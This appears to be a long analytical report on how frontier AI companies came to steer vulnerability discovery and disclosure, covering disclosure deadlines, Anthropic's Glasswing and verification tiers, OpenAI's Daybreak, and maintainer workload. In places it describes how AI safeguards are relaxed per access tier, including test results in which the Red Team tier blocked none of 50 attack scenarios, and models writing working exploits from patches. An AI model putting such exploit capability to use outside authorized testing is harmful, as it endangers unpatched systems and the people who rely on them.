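# Private AI companies as coordinators of national cyber defense

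## What it means to coordinate a cyber defense

Cyber defense means protecting computer systems from people who want to break into them, steal from them or shut them down. Much of it is finding and repairing vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could use. Software makers, independent researchers and public response teams have long shared this work. Since April 2026, frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have organized a growing part of it across hundreds of other organizations. They choose who gets their strongest tools, hold information about many of the flaws those tools find, and influence when everybody else learns of them, though no law gave them this role.

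### One flaw, from discovery to installation

In an invented example, three volunteers maintain a free, open-source library that unpacks compressed images. Hundreds of companies build it into their products, including a phone maker, a bank, a supplier of hospital records systems and a manufacturer of control panels for waterworks. The library reserves memory based on the image size listed in each file, without checking that the size is correct. An attacker can therefore send a file that lists a small size but contains a large image. The extra data overwrites neighboring memory, and a skilled attacker can arrange it so that the machine runs the attacker's own instructions.

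First, somebody has to find the flaw. The finder may be a researcher, a company's security team or a person running an AI model, and at first has only a file that makes the library crash. The next step is triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, and what to fix first. Triage is slow. Anthropic says that while its researchers were confirming and submitting one flaw in the Firefox browser, its model found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. The company now pays six outside security firms to reproduce what its models find in open-source code. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2, 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent of those to be real, including flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

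Next the finder writes privately to the three volunteers, describing the flaw and ideally proposing a repair. This begins coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells a product's maker about a flaw in private and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. If the volunteers do not answer, the finder can turn to a go-between. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying one after 15 days of silence. The best-known go-between in the United States is the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. If it accepts a case, CERT/CC contacts the maker, helps to develop and test the patch where necessary, and helps to warn the companies whose products contain the faulty code. If the maker stays silent, CERT/CC tries to alert those companies anyway and then publishes the flaw.

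The volunteers add the missing check and release a new version of the library. The phone maker still has to take that version into its own software, test it and ship it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Upstream code is the code that downstream products are built on. Willis points out that the flaw is fixed for the user only once the update is on the device. The hospital has to wait for its supplier, and then for a night when it can restart its machines.

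Eventually the finder publishes the flaw, which informs both the hospital and its attackers. People in the field disagree about how long to keep it secret first. Project Zero (2019) reports that its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so the team began to set deadlines. The software industry's convention became 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch came sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

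Two frontier companies abandoned that convention within three days of each other in November 2026. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that Project Zero would shorten its deadlines in stages, because vendors had warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unpatched flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) made a single, larger cut. CERT/CC argues in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet and that a shorter deadline would not realistically help. The *Disclosure Policy* of the Zero Day Initiative, a program of the security company Trend Micro, gives vendors the most time of the four.

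| Body | Usual time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw; later if a technical standard has to change |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days from the vendor's response | 30, 60 or 90 days when the vendor's earlier patch was faulty |
| Silvanovich, for Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | A separate Google policy if attackers are using the flaw; rare exceptions for hardware |
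| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from January 1, 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; 14 extra days for a vendor making progress |

### Why the steps need coordinating

The volunteers do not know everyone who uses their library. If they tell the phone maker early and it ships an update, the bank is exposed, but if they wait until every company is ready, they all wait for the slowest. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* says a coordinator will almost certainly miss some downstream vendor or leave others waiting. Experienced organizations also disagree about whom to warn. CERT/CC shares unpublished flaws with trusted parties who can help fix them, including critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. Project Zero refuses requests for early access by default because it has seen early sharing lead to a greater risk of leaks,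 slower patches and inconsistent rules about who was included.

Without a shared channel, whoever finds a flaw has to notify everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this in the reporting of flaws in AI systems themselves. Developers who receive a report do not pass it on by default, so a person who discovers a flaw common to several models has to write to each developer separately.

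Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the old version of the library with the new one, see the added check, and work out what happens without it. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes how a security researcher named Anand used language-model tools to turn a patched flaw in the React web framework into a working attack in 30 minutes. Experienced engineers used to need days for such work, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. One demonstration does not establish how fast attackers usually are, but Silvanovich considers a delay of zero a reasonable, if imperfect, model of their behavior.

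Project Zero and Anthropic draw different conclusions from this. Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing details, but it has stopped because it says the wait creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, though it has cut the period from 45 days to 30, so that users can install the fix before the full technical details are public. They disagree about how much a written explanation helps an attacker who already has the patch.

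Different people also report the same flaw. If one person can use a model to find the flaw in the image library, so can another, who may be a criminal. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the organizations that distribute the Linux operating system on a five-day embargo to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret while they prepared patches. The Decoder reports that others who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours. Anthropic says rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, though its announcement gives no rate.

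Collisions wear out the people who handle the reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, described processes "bursting at the seams". In an earlier message in the same thread, quoted by Tarreau (2026), Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports secret.

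AI models can search code for flaws cheaply and in parallel, but confirming a flaw, repairing it and getting the repair installed still take human attention. The bottleneck has therefore moved from finding flaws to fixing them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

Some of those 5,087 were recent, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, so the gap overstates the failure to repair flaws. But when maintainers can't repair everything at once, whoever decides the order of repairs has a large say in which systems become safe first.

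### The five decisions

In its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, defines a coordinator as an optional participant that can assist vendors and finders. That definition fits a go-between whom somebody has asked for help, but it leaves out a body that steers the process without calling itself a coordinator. This section needs a wider definition, in which a coordinator is a body whose decisions shape how and when many separate organizations find, share and repair security problems. Five decisions show whether a body fits this definition.

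- Who is admitted: whether the waterworks manufacturer gets the search tool or the early warning, or only the phone maker does.
- What is examined: whether anybody looks at the image library at all, or spends the month on a web browser.
- Who holds the findings: where the list of unrepaired flaws sits and who can read it. Anthropic, for example, holds confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported because it and its partners lack the capacity.
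- Who is told and when: the order of warnings, the deadline, and the pace at which reports reach a small team.
- Who can be cut off: which organization can lose the tool or the warnings, and on whose word.

A coordinator makes at least some of the five decisions for organizations it does not own, and those organizations cannot easily avoid the decisions it makes. A vendor makes or maintains a product and repairs it, as the three volunteers and the phone maker do. A participant, like the bank that receives an early warning, takes part under terms that others set. Vendors and participants also make many decisions, but about their own code and machines. The same company can be a vendor at one time and a coordinator at another.

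A de facto coordinator fills the role without a legal mandate. The European Union assigns the role by law. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the NIS2 directive designates the national CSIRT, a public incident response team, as coordinator between vendor and finder. Article 12 of the directive, reproduced in RGPD's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database*, gives that team the tasks of contacting the organizations concerned, assisting the finder and negotiating the disclosure timeline. Anthropic contacts organizations and negotiates timelines for flaws that its own models find, under terms that it wrote itself and revised in November 2026.

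A coordinator, whether public or private, is national when its decisions affect a country's essential services, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and communications. The image library reached the waterworks through a supplier, without any government deciding that it should run there, and whoever times the disclosure now also determines when the waterworks is exposed. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) includes a call for disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort involving governments and infrastructure operators as well as software vendors.

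### Hard cases

A firm that only sells a scanner is not a coordinator. It chooses its customers and can cancel their accounts, but the customer picks the code to scan, keeps the results and decides whom to tell. Anthropic sells such a tool, Claude Security, and customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, without having to work through volunteers and disclosure. A seller does become a coordinator if its scanner is far better than any other and it rations access, because refused customers have no comparable alternative and the seller is then deciding who can defend themselves.

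Only some bug bounty platforms, where researchers earn money for reporting flaws, are coordinators. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run rewards for client vendors, as TechTarget explains, so they provide a service to organizations that are looking after their own products. The Zero Day Initiative is a coordinator because it buys flaws from researchers before submitting them to vendors, and so holds the findings and sets the deadline. It also has a commercial reason to protect some people first, and may send protective filters to Trend Micro's own customers at the same time as it notifies the vendor.

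A cloud provider that automatically patches its customers is acting as a vendor rather than a coordinator, because it is repairing a service that it runs and they pay for. This is true even if it replaces the image library on its servers overnight and protects thousands of organizations that never heard of the flaw. Joining another organization's program does not make a provider a coordinator either. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, used Anthropic's model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, but it did so as a participant. A provider would become a coordinator if it learned of the flaw in secret and then decided which other companies should hear about it.

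Project Zero is the hardest case. It offers no tool or membership, so it cannot admit anyone or cut anyone off. Yet it chooses which products to examine, holds the findings, and publishes them on a date the vendor cannot veto. Vendors usually comply with its 90-day deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws, and only 95 had become public without a patch. The team credits its deadlines with making one vendor's responses 40 percent faster over seven years, but there is no comparison group, so other pressures may explain part of the improvement.

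Vendors' complaints are better evidence of Project Zero's influence. Some told the team that an aggressive deadline would push them to fix its reports before more severe ones from other people, so its deadlines can delay repairs to bugs it didn't report. The team also does not appear to spare its employer. On November 3, 2026, five of the six entries on the overdue list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. On this evidence, Project Zero is a de facto coordinator, though a narrow one. It controls what its researchers examine and when their findings become public, but it does not control access.

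Calling a body a coordinator describes what it does without implying that it should have that role. Legitimacy is the right, as distinct from the ability, to hold the role and make its decisions. Accountability is a duty to explain those decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Durability is the defense's ability to continue when the company's interests, finances, technical lead or relations with government change. Oversight consists of arrangements, such as audits, reporting duties and appeals, that let outsiders check and correct the coordinator's decisions.

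## How the AI companies' defense programs work

Anthropic and OpenAI let approved defenders use AI models for security work that the companies' safeguards block for the public. Both use tiered access, which gives users different levels of a model's cyber capability based on who they are and what they do. Anthropic began with a small invited group in April 2026 and opened applications for its strongest models in October. OpenAI also reviews applications, and in September it added a $1 billion subsidy aimed at public services and other defenders with little money.

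### Project Glasswing, by invitation

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them, mostly without human help. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted the makers of important software to search their code for flaws first.

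The company named eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device maker Apple; the hardware suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this invitation-only release a departure from how companies had released such models before. Open-source maintainers could apply for access without an invitation through a separate program, Claude for Open Source.

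Partners could run the model on their own products and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to search source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks made with the system owner's consent). It pledged up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organizations.

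In return for access, partners were to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose. It published a first update on May 22, halfway through that period. The update included combined totals and a few partners' results but omitted most details because they would have put users of unpatched software at risk.

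In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of many of the flaws it had found itself. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it does not reveal the text. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April. Until then, outsiders cannot judge the flaw's severity from the hash.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the program. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. Quartz (2026) lists regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the general public among the permitted recipients. It also reports that findings from large US banks reached community and regional banks that had no access to the model.

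Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, had pressed for the change. In a letter reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), he argued that a large hospital with access should be able to warn smaller ones that use similar software. His office credits the letter with the change. However, Quartz dates the letter to May 18 and says that Anthropic had begun sending out the new terms the week before, so other pressure probably played a part.

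Gottheimer and Anthropic also disagree about where the restriction came from. Gottheimer wrote that Anthropic required a non-disclosure agreement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Techzine that there was never a specific non-disclosure agreement for Glasswing, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and signed contracts that included it. In either case, organizations outside the program depended on contracts they had no part in.

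On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. The new organizations came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU agency ENISA also received access. Every new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

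According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company selected organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This favors suppliers, because an attack on a company that makes control panels for thousands of waterworks might affect that many people, while an attack on one city's waterworks would affect far fewer. The announcement does not include the individual estimates or explain how Anthropic made them, so a rejected supplier could not have checked Anthropic's judgment.

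Anthropic already considered the program too small. In the same announcement, it said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Claude Mythos 5 then succeeded the preview model, but US export controls suspended access to the new model in June until the Commerce Department cleared its return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

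### From invitation to application

Anthropic could not simply release Mythos to everyone who wanted to defend a system, because defenders and attackers may make the same requests. Its public models have classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, but these also block much legitimate security work.

Anthropic first responded by widening access to the model's results. On August 21 it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its scanning product for business customers. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security firms would build the model into their own products in a similar way, and that Anthropic had set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source projects with their security.

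On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had relaxed the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals who applied. Organizations that want Mythos can now apply for one of three tiers without waiting for an invitation, and individuals can apply for the lowest tier. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

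| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organizations | 25 | None |

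Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more evidence. For Defense Access, they prove their identity, describe their work and accept the terms, and organizations also confirm that they protect their accounts. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can support its application with one outside credential, such as full membership of FIRST or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Anthropic thus relies partly on the judgments of older security bodies. An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it is authorized to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

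Anthropic changed its criteria for granting access as well as the procedure. In June it chose organizations largely by how many people an attack on their code could harm. Since October it has considered what work the applicant does, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and how secure the applicant's accounts are. Running critical infrastructure is no longer enough to qualify for the strongest access, and Anthropic tells most infrastructure operators that Defense Access will suit them.

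Glasswing's existing members moved into Specialized Access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026, October version) exempted them from a new review for current models. Some organizations therefore have the least restricted access because Anthropic invited them in April or June, while a similar organization that applies today might get only Defense Access.

Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* reports Anthropic's results on CyScenarioBench, a test made up of multi-stage attacks. The safeguards on the public model blocked every attempt at the first prompt, and those on Defense Access blocked 46 of 50. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some destructive acts in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but for the attacks in this test, the only protection against a dishonest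 Red Team member was vetting beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program provides on-site engineers and threat research, as well as models, to people who protect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, names eleven companies that contribute expertise, including Dragos, Rockwell Automation, Accenture and Palo Alto Networks. Johnson also reports that Anthropic said in its announcement that it had offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states.

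The Cyber Mission also includes a free scanner for open-source projects. Maintainers who sign up get regular reports that explain each flaw, demonstrate it and suggest a patch. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic for everything its model had found, including unreviewed findings. The scanner's unreviewed reports reach them faster than reviewed ones would, but contain more errors.

By November the verification program covered a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had also begun considering applications from companies that want to build Mythos into narrowly limited defensive products, which it did not do when the program opened in October. Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of demand. Most customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, still could not join, because Bedrock did not support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic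 requires. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access users must have phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived access keys.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's program began as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI says an early version offered three levels of access. The public got the general model GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialized work. By May, Gottheimer had asked OpenAI to let its participants share their findings too.

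The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products and services, and has two approved tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking reported flaws. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and includes OpenAI's specialized cyber models. Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6 Cyber but needs separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception.

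Individuals face stricter limits at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue approval gets the same refusals from these models as the public. Under Anthropic's Defense Access, the same researcher could use Mythos 5.2 with somewhat relaxed safeguards.

These rules change often. In one November version of its help page, OpenAI offered relaxed safeguards on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, only to Red users. A later version extended them to Blue users in organizations with Red approval.

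OpenAI requires individual applicants to be adults with paid accounts, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key. It gave existing individual users until October 1 to meet the account requirements or lose access. Organizations apply through an administrator and describe their security work. Buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI also organizes some of Daybreak's work directly. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits use models to search open-source projects, have experts check the results, and prepare patches for the maintainers to accept or reject. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, 65 projects are under review. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to this and related open-source work.

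OpenAI promised a much larger sum, $1 billion in subsidized access over six months, through Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the program on September 3 at a meeting of 300 security leaders. If the six months began with the announcement, they would end in about early March 2027. State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, they can also get training and technical help. The pledge is for use of OpenAI's own models, so it probably costs the company less than $1 billion in cash.

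On September 23, OpenAI announced an agreement with the government of Ukraine, whose power grid Russian military hackers shut down in 2015. The agreement gives Ukrainian cybersecurity officials subsidized computing and access to OpenAI's cyber models through its Daybreak program. Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, says in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) that Ukraine will use the models to sort threats, review logs, list its systems, analyze code and confirm flaws. He says the country faces about 6,000 cyberattacks a year, and he expects the main gain to be speed, with human experts still in charge.

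Johnson reports that OpenAI pledged more than $1 billion to support the initiative. The amount is nearly the same as the worldwide pledge from three weeks earlier, so this may be the same pledge, in which case Ukraine's share is unknown. According to Johnson, the officials will run the models themselves, so OpenAI decides whether Ukraine has access and Ukraine decides how to use it. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company felt it was urgent to reach similar agreements with other governments.

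### Google, Microsoft and the August letter

Google and Microsoft both joined Anthropic's Glasswing program at its launch, and both offer Claude models through their cloud services. A customer who wants Mythos through either cloud still needs Anthropic's approval, and on one of Google's platforms must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Outside Glasswing, Google steers other organizations' repairs through Project Zero's deadlines, and Microsoft has organized other companies in takedowns, which cut criminals off from the machines they have infected.

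All four companies signed an open letter that OpenAI published on August 27, 2026. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, counted more than 100 signatories, including Amazon Web Services, Mastercard, Visa and CrowdStrike. A week later, OpenAI put the number above 150. According to the letter, defenders have a short time to use AI to repair old weaknesses before AI-powered attacks become more common and more complex.

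The letter asks every organization to make security an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and set higher standards for the technology it buys or builds, including code written by AI. It asks security companies to test their defenses against the strongest models and make AI tools affordable or otherwise accessible to operators of critical infrastructure. It asks governments to coordinate across borders, pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money, and impose consequences on attackers. It asks frontier companies for funding, training, support and responsible access to models, and for AI agents whose actions people can trace.

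None of the requests Otto reports would give governments or anyone else a say in whom the frontier companies admit. Anthropic had gone a little further in April, suggesting that an independent body of private and public organizations might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing. In October it put the merged program under its own rules, with a role for the US government in the top tier.

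### Who makes the five decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who is admitted to their programs. Anthropic's published rules are now fairly detailed about the evidence applicants must provide, though meeting them does not guarantee approval. Its October rules also list reasons for refusal, including the risk that a government could force an organization to hand over its access, and the risk of misuse when an organization mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, the rules do not name the US agency that takes part or specify whether it has a veto. A European grid operator that applies for this tier therefore needs a decision that involves an unnamed US agency.

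OpenAI's access rules mention no such government role. They list identity and trust checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, but set no threshold for any of these. The last factor could favor a large security company over a small hospital, since the hospital mainly protects itself. OpenAI names the kinds of organization that can register for the subsidized program, but its Daybreak page gives no rule for dividing the $1 billion among them.

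Participants mostly decide what to examine, within limits that the companies set. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict approved users to systems that those users own or have permission to test. The companies have more control over which open-source code is examined, because they can search it without becoming anyone's supplier. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. It described them as underpinning much of the internet but gave no rule for choosing them. Its newer scanner leaves the choice to maintainers who sign up. OpenAI's page gives the number of projects that Patch the Planet covers, but not how OpenAI and Trail of Bits selected them.

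Organizations that search their own code hold most of the findings. Anthropic had to estimate what Glasswing's partners had found by surveying some of them, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which suggests that Anthropic keeps no complete list. But the verification program normally requires members to let Anthropic retain data from their use of the models to check for misuse, and that data could include details of unrepaired flaws. Some organizations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible members keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI also retains Daybreak users' data by default, though they can arrange an exemption separately.

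Since May, Glasswing partners have decided whom to tell about their findings and when, subject to the usual disclosure norms. Anthropic's disclosure policy sets the deadlines for flaws that the company finds itself, and Anthropic also controls how quickly reports reach a project. In spring, several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to slow down. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and Trail of Bits coordinate disclosure, and the maintainers decide which patches to accept. OpenAI's access rules for Daybreak contain no disclosure timetable.

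Each company can cut off its users. Anthropic's current rules allow it to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The October version reserved the same power without stating a reason. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but the rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI tells users with blocked requests to contact support, and its access rules do not describe how it would withdraw an organization's approval or how much notice it would give. The export-control order in June showed that the US government can also stop access, even for organizations that have followed all of Anthropic's rules.

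## What the programs have found and fixed

Anthropic's running totals of flaws found and fixed cover only open-source software. For the large companies in Project Glasswing, the best evidence is the public catalog of flaws in their products.

### From candidate flaw to patch

By May 22, 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. The table tracks these 6,202 through the process Anthropic described that day.

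| Stage | Flaws | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 28.2% of those rated |
| Valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of those assessed |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those assessed |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Includes some that nobody had assessed |
| Patched | 75 | 14.2% of those reported |
| Patched, with a public advisory | 65 | 86.7% of those patched |

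Anthropic projected that the model had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. It applied the 62.4 percent rate to all 6,202 reports, which assumes that the 4,450 unassessed reports resemble the assessed ones. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower.

The projection also relies on security firms' severity ratings, and maintainers may rate fewer flaws as severe. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of its findings that had ratings from both the model and a maintainer. The model rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

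Anthropic attributed the low number of patches to unannounced fixes, overloaded maintainers, and the 90-day disclosure window, which was still open for many reports. It also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But in May that average could only include flaws already patched, so it left out the slowest repairs.

Later figures suggest that the 90-day window was only part of the explanation. Across all severities, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, or 6 percent. By November 2, they were known to have patched 629, or 12 percent of the flaws reported by then. Even if all 629 had been reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of that early group after more than five months. This upper limit is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

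According to Anthropic, 71 percent of these reports in May and 63 percent in November reached maintainers without outside review. The high share of valid findings on its dashboard is based only on flaws that security firms reviewed, so it does not measure the accuracy of most of the reports maintainers received.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data where Garrity works, gives a much lower number of fixes, 217. Cornelißen checked both numbers in *Glasswing* (2026) and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows of. VulnCheck concluded from the ledger's gain of only 15 fixes between September and November that repairs had nearly stopped. But Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over about the same period, from the 421 that Garrity recorded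 in September.

VulnCheck also took a jump in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. Anthropic had already reported many of these duplicates, so some maintainers had to read about the same flaw more than once. Garrity's September analysis offers better evidence of delay, since it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

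### The burden on maintainers

Even a short list of findings can take hours to check. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, described a report in which Mythos listed five "confirmed" flaws. After several hours, the curl team decided that three were false alarms about behavior the project had already documented, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

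Reports from other people were arriving faster too. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. He said the reports were much better than before and usually long and detailed. Better reports don't necessarily save time, because the team has to study a plausible one before rejecting it.

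OpenAI's work added to maintainers' workload. An engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. The curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) wrote about them in *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*. Anthropic can slow its own reports when maintainers ask, but it cannot control how many arrive from OpenAI or independent researchers.

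In the fall, curl received 45 reports from Anthropic's new open-source scanner. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Stenberg's team had judged 19 of the first 34 not to be vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The other nine were awaiting a decision, according to VulnCheck. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team has raised its standard for calling something even a low-severity vulnerability, which may explain some of the rejections.

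Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly because handling them privately takes up a small team's time. Stenberg says the change lets anyone help assess and fix the flaws.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused all its security operations from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026) says in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching in that field and that the break was meant to make the work sustainable. No emergency interrupted it. The foundation still published 34 vulnerabilities in September, more than in any earlier month. These accounts come from only two prominent groups, but they match what several other maintainers told Anthropic in the spring.

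### The rise in published flaws

Large companies have published many more security flaws since Anthropic announced Mythos. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the CVEs (entries in the main public catalog of vulnerabilities) from 21 major software and hardware organizations. They published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before the announcement.

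The rise then spread far beyond those 21. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows monthly publications from all sources growing from 5,923 in March to 17,223 in November. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 forecasters at FIRST raised their estimate for the year to roughly 66,000. By Epoch's count, the total passed that number in September.

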